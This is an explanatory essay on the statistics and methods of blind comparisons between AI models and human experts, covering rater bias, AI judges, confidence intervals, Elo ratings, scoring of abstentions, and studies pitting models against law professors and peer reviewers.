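A rater's opinion of an answer also depends on where they think it came from. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models for three tasks. They first read a web page describing the model, but for two-thirds of them the page described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use. People who had read about a stronger model began with a higher opinion of the model's intelligence, rating it 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close,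 even though the people who had read the flattering description had used weaker models on average.

The quality of the work that people and models produced together depended on the real model, and the description had no detectable effect on it. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinions changed, but the quality of the work did not. People rated the model after a session, so the effect on ratings of single answers may be smaller. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity, or measuring what raters expect and adjusting for it.

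Labelling answers as AI-written has had mixed effects. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed 641 participants relationship advice written by people and by GPT-4. They told some that people had written all of it, others that AI had, and told the rest nothing.

| Real author | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
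| People | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

These are average ratings out of 5 for overall quality. GPT-4's advice scored higher under every label, and the labels had no statistically significant effect. In a second experiment, the AI label lowered ratings, but by less than GPT-4's advantage. The researchers had chosen the texts that earlier readers thought sounded most human, so the labels were probably easier to believe than they would be for typical chatbot answers.

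In other studies the label made no difference to ratings, or even helped the AI. *Know Your Author* (Todasco, 2026) gave 254 people very short stories and found that labels did not systematically change their average ratings, although readers thought a story labelled as human had taken much longer to write. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose between three research abstracts, one by people, one by people with AI editing, and one by AI. When they knew which was which, 55% chose the AI-edited one. When they had to guess, they showed no clear preference.

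AI judges need blinding as well. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges chose AI-written passages over human ones 49.4% of the time without labels, but only 29.8% with correct labels. A label can shift results in either direction, so it is better to hide the source than to apply a fixed correction to labelled results.

### When style gives the author away

A blind comparison hides the author's name, but raters can still guess who wrote an answer. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists tried to pick out the expert's summary from four, three of which were written by models. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They mentioned clues such as the choice of references, the focus of the summary and typing errors.

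Judges' guesses about who made something can also matter, even when they are wrong. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI, then named a favourite. People thought their favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people thought the same pictures were human-made only 54.6% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment where 230 people rated poems, guessing who wrote each one after rating it. The difference in ratings between poems people thought were written by humans and those they thought were written by AI was about as large as the effect of telling people who the author was.

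Either people enjoy a work more when they believe that a person made it, or they assume that anything they enjoy must be human. If the second explanation is even partly right, keeping only the ratings from people who guessed the author wrongly would make the AI look better than it is. A researcher might do this to ensure that the raters were truly blind, but it would select the AI answers that people liked enough to take for human, and the human answers that they disliked enough to take for AI.

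Researchers should make the answers harder to tell apart before anyone rates them, by removing bold text and headings, using one font and deleting phrases such as "as an AI". After the rating, each rater should guess whether a person or a model wrote each answer, and the study should report how often the guesses were right. Rewriting every answer in a common style would hide more, but raters would then be judging the rewrites instead of the original answers.

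### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of rater agreement is the share of cases in which two raters reach the same verdict. Suppose they judge 100 pairs:

| | Rater B prefers the model | Rater B prefers the person |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A prefers the model | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A prefers the person | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 pairs. But each prefers the model 80% of the time, so they would often agree even if they chose at random in those proportions. Both would pick the model in $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of pairs and the person in $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually fill:

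$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the four numbers in the table were 40, 10, 10 and 40, the raters would still agree on 80% of the pairs, but chance would give only 50% and kappa would be 0.6. A percentage such as the 71% agreement among GDPval's experts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often raters gave each verdict. Kappa also depends on these frequencies, so it can be low simply because one side nearly always wins.

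Low agreement makes any single verdict unreliable, but an average over many raters can still be reliable. If the scores of two raters correlate at $r$, the average score of $k$ raters correlates with the average of another $k$ like them at

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k - 1)\,r}$$

If the correlation between two raters' scores is $r = 0.36$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for the average of three raters and 0.85 for the average of ten. Adding raters helps most when they disagree because of carelessness or vague instructions, though clarifying the instructions may cost less.

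Raters may also disagree because they value different things. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts partly reflects the subject itself, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can hide important differences between raters. If half the raters want a brief answer and half want a thorough one, the average describes neither group. In that case, researchers should report how many raters preferred each answer and why. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because raters who all favour long answers will agree whether or not those answers are right.

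### AI judges

To use an AI judge, a researcher gives a language model the question, the answers and the scoring instructions, and asks it to mark the answers or choose between them. This makes very large studies affordable. Ansari and colleagues, for example, collected 13,760 judgements, most of which covered eight answers each. Early results were encouraging. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which chatbot answer was better.

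AI judges often favour their own answers. A judge that ranks its own answers highly isn't necessarily biased, because the answers may be good. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers to the doctors' questions above 99.4% of the others, but the other judges also ranked it first overall. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference was 0.97 places for Claude Opus 5 and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

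The judges did this without being told who wrote the answers, and adding the names changed the average by less than a tenth of a place. The judges were probably responding to a familiar style. The study measures bias by comparing each judge with other AI judges, so it can't show which judge a doctor would agree with.

Judges ranked answers from their own model family (models from the same developer) an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much judges favour other models in their family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured family preference more directly by having large models judge smaller ones. Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own, so family preference is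 worth measuring in each study.

Using judges from several developers helps when the competitors are all models. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language skills, used a panel of judges from three developers, measured how much each favoured itself, and checked the panel against professional translators and other annotators. It also had models translate English sentences into another language and back, so the judges only had to compare two English texts. A mixed panel is less helpful when a model competes with a person, because every judge may prefer text that sounds like AI.

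Agreement within the panel can't rule this out. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| What they judged | Two AI judges | Two people | An AI judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
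| Whether the answer made things up | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as the human raters agreed among themselves, but they agreed much less with people. Most of this gap disappeared on the third criterion, which raters could check against stated requirements. The gap was larger when 14 AI judges chose the better of two answers to health questions, with a kappa of 0.445 between AI judges and 0.128 between AI judges and people. Agreement among the human raters wasn't available for those questions, so inconsistent human ratings may explain some of the gap.

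Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias that they all share. Suppose judge $k$ gives an answer the score $h + b + e_k$, where $h$ is the average score people would give, $b$ is the shared bias and $e_k$ is the judge's own random error. Averaging many judges removes the random errors and leaves $h + b$. The panel will look very consistent, but its scores will still differ from people's average score by $b$.

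Researchers therefore have to check an AI judge against people, and the comparison has to be fair. Averaging several people's scores removes some of their random errors, which makes the average easier to match than any one person's scores. On the task requirements, the AI judges' correlation with people rises from 0.42 to 0.52 if researchers use the average of all three people. The correlation between two people is only 0.47, so the AI judges would wrongly seem better than a human rater. Mukherjee and colleagues instead set one person aside and compared both that person and the AI judge with the average of the other two.

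An overall check of a judge's accuracy can also miss differences between sources of answers. When Morabito and colleagues used GPT-5 to score their participants' work, its scores had a correlation of 0.301 with those of human raters, almost the same as the 0.298 between the raters themselves. But the correlation was 0.483 for work done with Claude models and only 0.179 for work done with GPT models. Researchers comparing people with a model should check the judge's scores for human and model answers separately, because a judge that scores the model's answers half a point too high and human answers accurately will give the model a false half-point advantage.

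If an AI judge's error is stable, a human-rated sample can correct it. Suppose the judge gives the model an 80% win rate on 2,000 pairs, and people rate a random 200 of them. If the model wins 80% of those 200 according to the judge but 70% according to the people, the best estimate for all 2,000 is about 70%. The judge's other 1,800 verdicts make that estimate more precise only to the extent that the judge and the people tend to choose the same winners.

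## Calculating the result and its uncertainty

Suppose a researcher draws 50 questions at random from a population of questions. A model answers all of them, a different person answers each one, and a fresh group of 20 raters judges each pair of answers blind. The raters prefer the model's answer in 600 of the 1,000 judgements, so its win rate is 60%. Another 50 questions would have given a somewhat different figure, so the researcher must estimate how far the win rate over the whole population of questions might be from 60%.

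The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance. For $n$ independent judgements and a win rate of $p$, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} = 0.0155$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Intervals made this way contain the true value in about 95% of studies. Here, 1.96 standard errors is 3 points, so the interval is 57% to 63%.

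That margin is too small, because the judgements aren't independent. If the model answers question 7 badly, most of the 20 raters will prefer the person's answer, and the twentieth judgement will add little to the first few. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judgements on the same question, and $m$ the number of judgements on each. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by a factor called the design effect:

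$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 judgements provide only as much information as $1000 / 4.8 \approx 208$ independent ones. The margin of error rises to 6.7 points, and the interval widens to 53%–67%.

The researcher can calculate the correct standard error without knowing $\rho$ by finding the model's win rate on each question and treating those 50 win rates as the data. If their standard deviation is 24 points, the standard error is $24/\sqrt{50} = 3.4$ points, the same as before. The researcher can also draw new samples of 50 from the tested questions many times, with repeats allowed, and measure how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

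Miller measured the effect of such clustering in tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of this ratio, or about 9 for DROP, so the DROP questions gave the same precision as about a ninth as many independent questions.

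A small margin is right for a claim about the tested questions alone, and in the invented study it would be 2.7 points. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, where nobody needs to generalise to other questions.

### Why more questions help more than more judgements

The table shows the margin for other versions of the study, all with a win rate of 60% and a correlation of 0.2.

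| Questions | Judgements on each | Total judgements | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 6.7 points |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 6.4 |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 6.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 |

Doubling the number of judgements on the same 50 questions barely reduces the margin of error, while spreading the original 1,000 judgements over 200 questions cuts it by more than a third. Extra judgements make the result for each tested question more exact, but they can't show how the model would have done on other questions. New questions also need new human answers, which may cost much more than judgements, so 200 questions with five judgements each are probably better value than 1,000 questions with one each.

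Repeated answers from a model have the same limitation. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only two-thirds.

Researchers should do these calculations before collecting data. If the true win rate were 60%, the original design would produce an interval entirely above 50% about 84% of the time. If it were 55%, this would happen only about 30% of the time, so the study would usually be inconclusive. For two models that take the same test, Miller estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference requires about 970 questions. Ayers and colleagues had 195 questions and the doctors in the Microsoft study had 56 cases, which was enough to detect the very large gaps in those studies but not small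 ones.

### Paired differences

When raters give marks instead of choosing a winner, the researcher should subtract the person's mark from the model's on each question and then average these paired differences. If the marks have standard deviations $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_H$ across $N$ questions and correlate at $r$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_H^2 - 2r\,\sigma_M \sigma_H}{N}}$$

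Suppose the model averages 7.0 on 50 questions and people average 6.4, with a standard deviation of 2 on each side. Ignoring the pairing amounts to setting $r$ to zero. This gives a margin of 0.78, so a researcher can't rule out that the lead of 0.6 is due to chance. If $r$ is actually 0.6, the correct margin is 0.50, which is smaller than the lead. The margin shrinks because hard questions lower both marks, and subtracting one mark from the other removes this shared effect.

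The gain can be large when both sets of answers come from models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models that each solve about half the problems must typically differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with several answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Comparisons with people may benefit less. When NIST tested 22 models on GPQA Diamond, how hard a question was for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. The writers may have judged difficulty badly. But if people and models struggle with different questions, $r$ will be low. At $r = 0.1$, the margin in the example would be 0.74 and the lead would again be unclear.

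### Ties

Suppose the raters in the first study could also declare a tie, and they recorded 520 wins for the model, 320 losses and 160 ties. The reported win rate then depends on a choice that many readers won't notice:

| Treatment of ties | Model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each side | 60% |
| Left out | 61.9% |
| Counted as wins for the model | 68% |
| Counted as losses for the model | 52% |

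Of these methods, only giving each side half a win for a tie treats both sides equally and keeps all the judgements. GDPval's score of 47.6% counted ties in the model's favour, so it would be lower under this rule. Leaving ties out also treats both sides equally, but it can make a trivial lead look large. For example, two wins, one loss and 97 ties would become a win rate of 67%, although the raters nearly always saw no difference.

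### Raters and the people who answered

The invented study had new raters and a new human writer for every question, which few researchers could afford. If the same 20 raters judge all 50 pairs, some of them may lean towards the model's style throughout. If five people write ten answers each, one weak writer can lower the human side on a fifth of the questions. The variance of the result then has four parts:

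$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N_q} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{N_r} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N_w} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}$$

The subscripts stand for questions, raters, writers and everything else, and $N$ is the total number of judgements. Each part of the uncertainty shrinks only when the corresponding number grows, so adding questions can't make up for having too few writers.

Suppose two judgements by the same rater on different questions correlate at 0.05, and so do two judgements on different answers by the same writer. These correlations seem negligible, but they nearly double the margin:

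| Design | Margin |
|---|---|
| New raters and a new writer for each question | 6.7 points |
| The same 20 raters throughout | 8.2 |
| The same 20 raters, and five writers with ten answers each | 12.2 |

With five writers, the interval runs from 48% to 72%, so the study no longer establishes that the model wins more than half the time. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because five people are too few to show how much writers vary.

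Researchers usually estimate the four parts with a mixed model, a kind of regression with a separate term for each source of variation. The terms they include determine which claim the interval applies to. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 with six senior diabetes specialists in Britain. Each specialist wrote 24 answers. Three specialists rated each answer blind, and none rated their own. The chatbot averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the specialists 3.58, a difference of 0.78 with an interval from 0.69 to 0.87.

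The mixed model accounted for differences between patient cases and between raters, but not between the specialists who wrote the answers. The interval is therefore too narrow for a claim about diabetes specialists in general, since six other specialists might have written better or worse answers. We can be more confident that the chatbot scored higher than about how much higher it scored, because its scores tended to be higher than those of each of the six specialists.

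The choice of AI judge also adds uncertainty. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgements by nine AI judges, one of them deliberately weak. With one judge and 30 questions, two models had to differ by at least 0.58 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the test, for the gap to stand out from chance. Unlimited questions would have lowered this only to between 0.40 and 1.09 points, because a judge that favours one model's style may do so on every question. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. When the judges chose between two answers, shown in both orders, instead of marking each one, the choice of judge hardly affected the result.

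A larger sample can make a confidence interval less trustworthy if the interval ignores the uncertainty from choices such as which judge to use. If the choice of judge has shifted a result by four points, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value until it no longer contains the right one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in two applications.

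### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo

When many competitors meet in pairs, researchers often summarise the results with the Bradley-Terry model. Without any adjustment for style, its formula for two competitors with strengths $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Turning the formula round gives the difference in strength from the win rate $p$:

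$$\beta_A - \beta_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so the difference in strength is $\ln 3 = 1.10$. Elo, a rating scale from chess, expresses this difference in other units as $400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 191 points for a 75% win rate.

| Win rate | Log-odds | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
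| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 |

The model in the invented study leads by 70 Elo points, with an interval from 23 to 120.

The Bradley-Terry model also predicts results between competitors that were never compared directly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the log-odds add up to 2.20, so A should beat C 90% of the time. Real preferences may not follow this pattern, so raters should compare A and C directly if that result matters.

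Only differences between strengths enter the formula, so adding 500 points to every competitor's score would change none of the predictions. Evaluators therefore fix the scale by giving one competitor an arbitrary score. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a score of 1600 by definition, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, give or take 26. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would beat the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time. The next two models, at 1857 and 1856, are too close to Opus 5.5 to tell which of the three is strongest. AA-Briefcase, a different test run by the same firm, sets GPT-5.5 at 1000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so scores from the two tests can't be compared directly.

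These Elo scores don't show how a model compares with a person. The tasks come from GDPval, where professionals did the same work, but that work would have to be included in the comparisons. Suppose it were, and professionals won 25% of their comparisons with the DeepSeek model. They would score 1409, and the Bradley-Terry model would predict that Opus 5.5, which scores 1866, beats them 93% of the time. If they won 75% instead, they would score 1791, and the predicted win rate for Opus 5.5 would fall to 61% even though its own score stayed the same.

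### Rare, costly mistakes

Suppose an answerer's replies are usually worth 8 points to the person who asked, but one in a hundred does harm that costs 1,000 points. The expected value of a reply is

$$0.99 \times 8 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -2.08$$

A second answerer whose replies are always worth 5 points would lose 99% of the comparisons and still be the better choice. The first answerer would be better only if fewer than about 0.3% of its replies were harmful.

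A study with 50 questions would probably miss the problem, because the chance that none of the 50 replies is harmful is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. If none is harmful, every reply is worth 8 points, the standard error is zero, and the answerer seems excellent and perfectly reliable. The usual formula fails here because a sample without rare mistakes contains no information about how bad they are.

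When a study finds no harmful answers among $n$ independent ones, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 answers with no harmful ones. A design that needs fewer answers includes extra questions of the kinds most likely to cause harm, then weights each kind by its true share of questions when calculating the overall rate.

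People make harmful mistakes too, so a study must look for them in both the model's answers and the human ones. In the diabetes study, Guo and colleagues reported major safety concerns in 3 of 432 ratings for the chatbot and 3 of 432 for the specialists. Even if all the ratings were independent, a count of three would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%, so either group could give dangerous advice several times as often as the other.

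The penalty of 1,000 points is a value judgement, and readers may disagree with it. A researcher can instead report the penalty at which the ranking changes. With one harmful reply in a hundred, the brilliant answerer scores lower than the dull one once the penalty for a harmful reply exceeds 292 points. Readers can then decide whether the harm in question deserves a larger penalty than that.

### Scoring "I don't know"

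If "I don't know" scores 0 and so does a wrong answer, guessing can only help. To reward honesty, a test has to subtract something for wrong answers. With 1 point for a right answer, a penalty of $k$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining, someone whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect

$$p - k(1 - p)$$

points from answering. This is positive only if $p$ is above $k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 1, it pays to answer when the chance of being right is over 50%. With a penalty of 9, the chance has to be over 90%. The penalty should match the harm that a wrong answer does compared with no answer, so it should be higher for drug doses than for a pub quiz.

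Artificial Analysis (2025) chose a penalty of 1 for its AA-Omniscience test. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among replies that weren't correct. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm's updated edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy and lists two Gemini 4 models at 4%.

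A low rate doesn't make a model the best source of answers, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, at 67, with 79% of its answers right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% were wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. It ranks first even though it guessed wrongly on about 57% of the questions it didn't get right (12 of every 21), because there were so few of those questions.

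A higher penalty could change the order. Suppose a cautious model gets 60% right, 2% wrong and declines the rest:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 67 | 58 |
| 2 | 55 | 56 |
| 5 | 19 | 50 |

The scoring rule has changed a real ranking. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on accuracy, with 67%, but GPT-6 Astra ranked first on net score, by 44 to 43. That one-point gap could easily be chance.

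The instructions should let both people and models decline to answer, and should state the penalty for wrong answers before they start. Otherwise, people who are used to exams without penalties may guess at everything, and the study would measure their exam habits.

### What result would justify each claim

To claim that a model answers "better on average", a study needs scores for both the model's and the people's answers, with agreed values for harmful answers and for "I don't know". The 95% interval for the average difference in scores (model minus human) should lie entirely above zero and allow for variation between questions, raters and writers. A win rate whose interval lies above 50% supports only the claim that raters usually prefer the model's answers.

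Claiming that a model is "no worse" requires a limit, set in advance, on how much worse it could be before the difference would matter. The lower end of the interval then has to be above that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this, because a researcher who has seen the result can always find a limit that it satisfies. The table shows four possible results when the limit is 0.3 points.

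| Model's lead | 95% interval | Better on average? | No worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 | Not shown | Yes |
| −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 | No, slightly worse | Yes |
| 0.0 | −0.7 to 0.7 | Not shown | Not shown |

Researchers often misread results like the one in the last row. A study that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one, and here the model could be 0.7 points worse. In the third row the model is worse, but by less than the limit for a difference that matters.

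A researcher who tests several models has several chances of a lucky result. If ten models were exactly as good as people, and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would appear better using 95% intervals would be $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends correcting for this. The simplest correction for ten models is to use 99.5% intervals, which extend 2.81 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

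To claim that a model answers better than most people, a researcher needs each person's average score, preferably on the same questions. If the model's average is higher than those of 70 people out of 100, sampling people gives a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The interval, 61% to 79%, is entirely above 50%, so the claim holds for those questions. To extend it to the whole population of questions, the researcher must also account for the uncertainty from sampling questions.

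Each person also has to answer enough questions, or luck will spread out people's scores and put some people who are worse than the model above it. For example, if people's true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point and the model is 1 point above their mean, the model beats 84% of them. But if luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 point to each person's score, the model will seem to beat only 76%.

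## What blind comparisons have found

Researchers have recently compared models with law professors, paid peer reviewers and diabetes specialists while hiding who wrote each answer, and the models usually won. But some studies asked the professionals for their best work and others for a few minutes' writing, so equally large wins can support quite different claims. People did better on some measures, notably the variety of points they raised.

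### Contract law

The 75% win rate that Toohey reported comes from *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). The study's sixteen professors, from fourteen American law schools, all taught contract law from the same textbook. Each wrote eight questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class. The researchers picked 40 of these, ten each on what a case or statute says, what a legal doctrine means, how the law applies to an invented situation, and what policy lies behind a rule.

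Each professor then answered ten questions that someone else had written. The researchers asked them to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM, a Google product, could consult the textbook. The researchers asked both systems for answers of about 90 words, the average length of the sample answers professors had submitted with their questions.

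The professors also rated the answers. They saw two unnamed answers side by side in random positions, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as harmful to learning. They made 2,918 comparisons in all, including some between the two AI systems.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors |
|---|---|---|---|
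| Win rate, model against professors | 75.9% | 74.8% | 24.7% |
| Harmful answers | 3.4% | 3.6% | 12.1% |

Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the models, so the best one roughly matched them. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, that professor came second, behind Gemini and ahead of NotebookLM, though the gap with Gemini could have been due to chance. The study therefore supports the claim that the models outperformed the average professor in the group, but not that they outperformed the best one.

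Sixteen professors is a small sample when their results range from 3% to 51%. But even with the widest spread that range allows, the margin of error from the choice of professors would be only about 12 points. The models were 25 points above an even result, so a different sixteen professors of the same kind would probably have lost too.

All sixteen raters preferred the models overall, and the one who favored them least still chose them in 56% of comparisons. Professors whose own answers had done well were about as likely as the others to choose the model's, so the models don't seem to have impressed only weaker judges. Gemini's win rate was 77% on questions about cases and statutes and 74% on invented situations, where the answerer has to apply the rules to new facts, so the models didn't win only by remembering cases.

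The raters agreed less about individual answers. Two raters who each independently chose Gemini 76% of the time would agree on about 63% of pairs by chance. The raters actually agreed on about 77% of pairs for policy questions, 68% for cases and statutes, and 65% for the other two kinds. Salinas and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of a shared professional standard. By this rough calculation, the evidence is fairly strong for policy questions and weak for the rest.

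The harm figures count how often professors flagged an answer as one that would mislead a student, not how often students were misled. The rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1%, which was lower than either model's rate, to nearly 40%. Leaving out the professor with the highest rate would lower the human average only to about 10%, so that professor alone doesn't account for the gap between the professors and the models.

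#### Style, time and volunteers

To test whether style explained the models' wins, the researchers measured seven features of each answer, including length, structure, readability and confident tone. They then used the differences between the paired answers to predict the winner. Only greater length was clearly associated with winning more often. More readable answers won less often, as did answers with more questions and other teaching prompts.

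The models won more often than the seven features predicted, and the difference was largest where the prediction was least favourable to them, so length and tone alone don't seem to explain the result. But the features leave out many aspects of style, such as how smoothly one sentence leads to the next. The researchers also left encouraging phrases in the answers, since professors used them too.

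The three-minute time limit is a more serious concern. It's realistic for a question after class, but it leaves little time to check a detail or rewrite a clumsy sentence. The result hardly changed when the researchers removed answers to questions that professors had marked as unfamiliar, so lack of knowledge about the topic doesn't explain it. The study doesn't show how well professors would have answered with half an hour and a law library.

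The researchers invited all sixty professors who had recently taught from the textbook, and only these sixteen agreed. Compared with the full sixty, the volunteers were more often tenured (94% against 83%) and more often taught at one of the country's fourteen top-ranked schools (38% against 22%). There is no obvious reason why they would write worse answers than their colleagues. But they also rated the answers, and people who volunteer for such a study may like AI-style explanations more than most professors do. They are also co-authors of the paper, and three of them wrote the textbook.

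#### Ranking newer models with an AI judge

The professors made their comparisons in August 2025. To include later models, Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick as an AI judge. They first tested the judge on 754 pairs of answers. For each professor, they checked how often that professor and the judge each agreed with the majority of the other professors. The judge agreed with the majority as often as the most typical professor did.

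It then judged 42,652 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, ChatGPT 5.4 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third. Every AI system ranked above the professors. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The check on the AI judge was easier to pass than it sounds, because in comparisons between a professor and a model, a judge that always chose the model would have matched about three-quarters of the professors' individual verdicts. The check also covered answers from only two AI systems, both from Google. The ranking is decent evidence that newer models also beat these professors' quick answers, but much weaker evidence about the order of the top models.

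### Peer review against paid experts

Before publishing a research paper, a journal usually asks other researchers in the field to point out its weaknesses and advise the editor. These peer reviewers are normally unpaid and often in a hurry, so a model could outperform them without being very good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses a more demanding comparison.

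The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. The service pays its reviewers well and asks for at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who know that good reviews may lead to more work. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. These reviewers are a much stronger human comparison group than the forum physicians in the study by Ayers and colleagues.

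The study covered all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted from 2019 to 2026, which had 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web access. With web access, it made about 12 searches per review. The researchers wrote the special prompt before any judging and never adjusted it in response to scores.

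The AI judge, GPT-5.5, came from a different developer than Claude. It compared each human review with the AI one in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times. According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), the review that Claude wrote with web access won 132 of the 134 comparisons. The other two had no winner because the judge changed its choice when the order changed. EconoTimes also noticed that one figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a small inconsistency the paper doesn't explain.

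A judge that sees only the reviews can't tell whether a criticism is true. In a later check, the researchers also gave GPT-5.5 the manuscripts. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 comparisons. Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews also kept their lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in an AI style.

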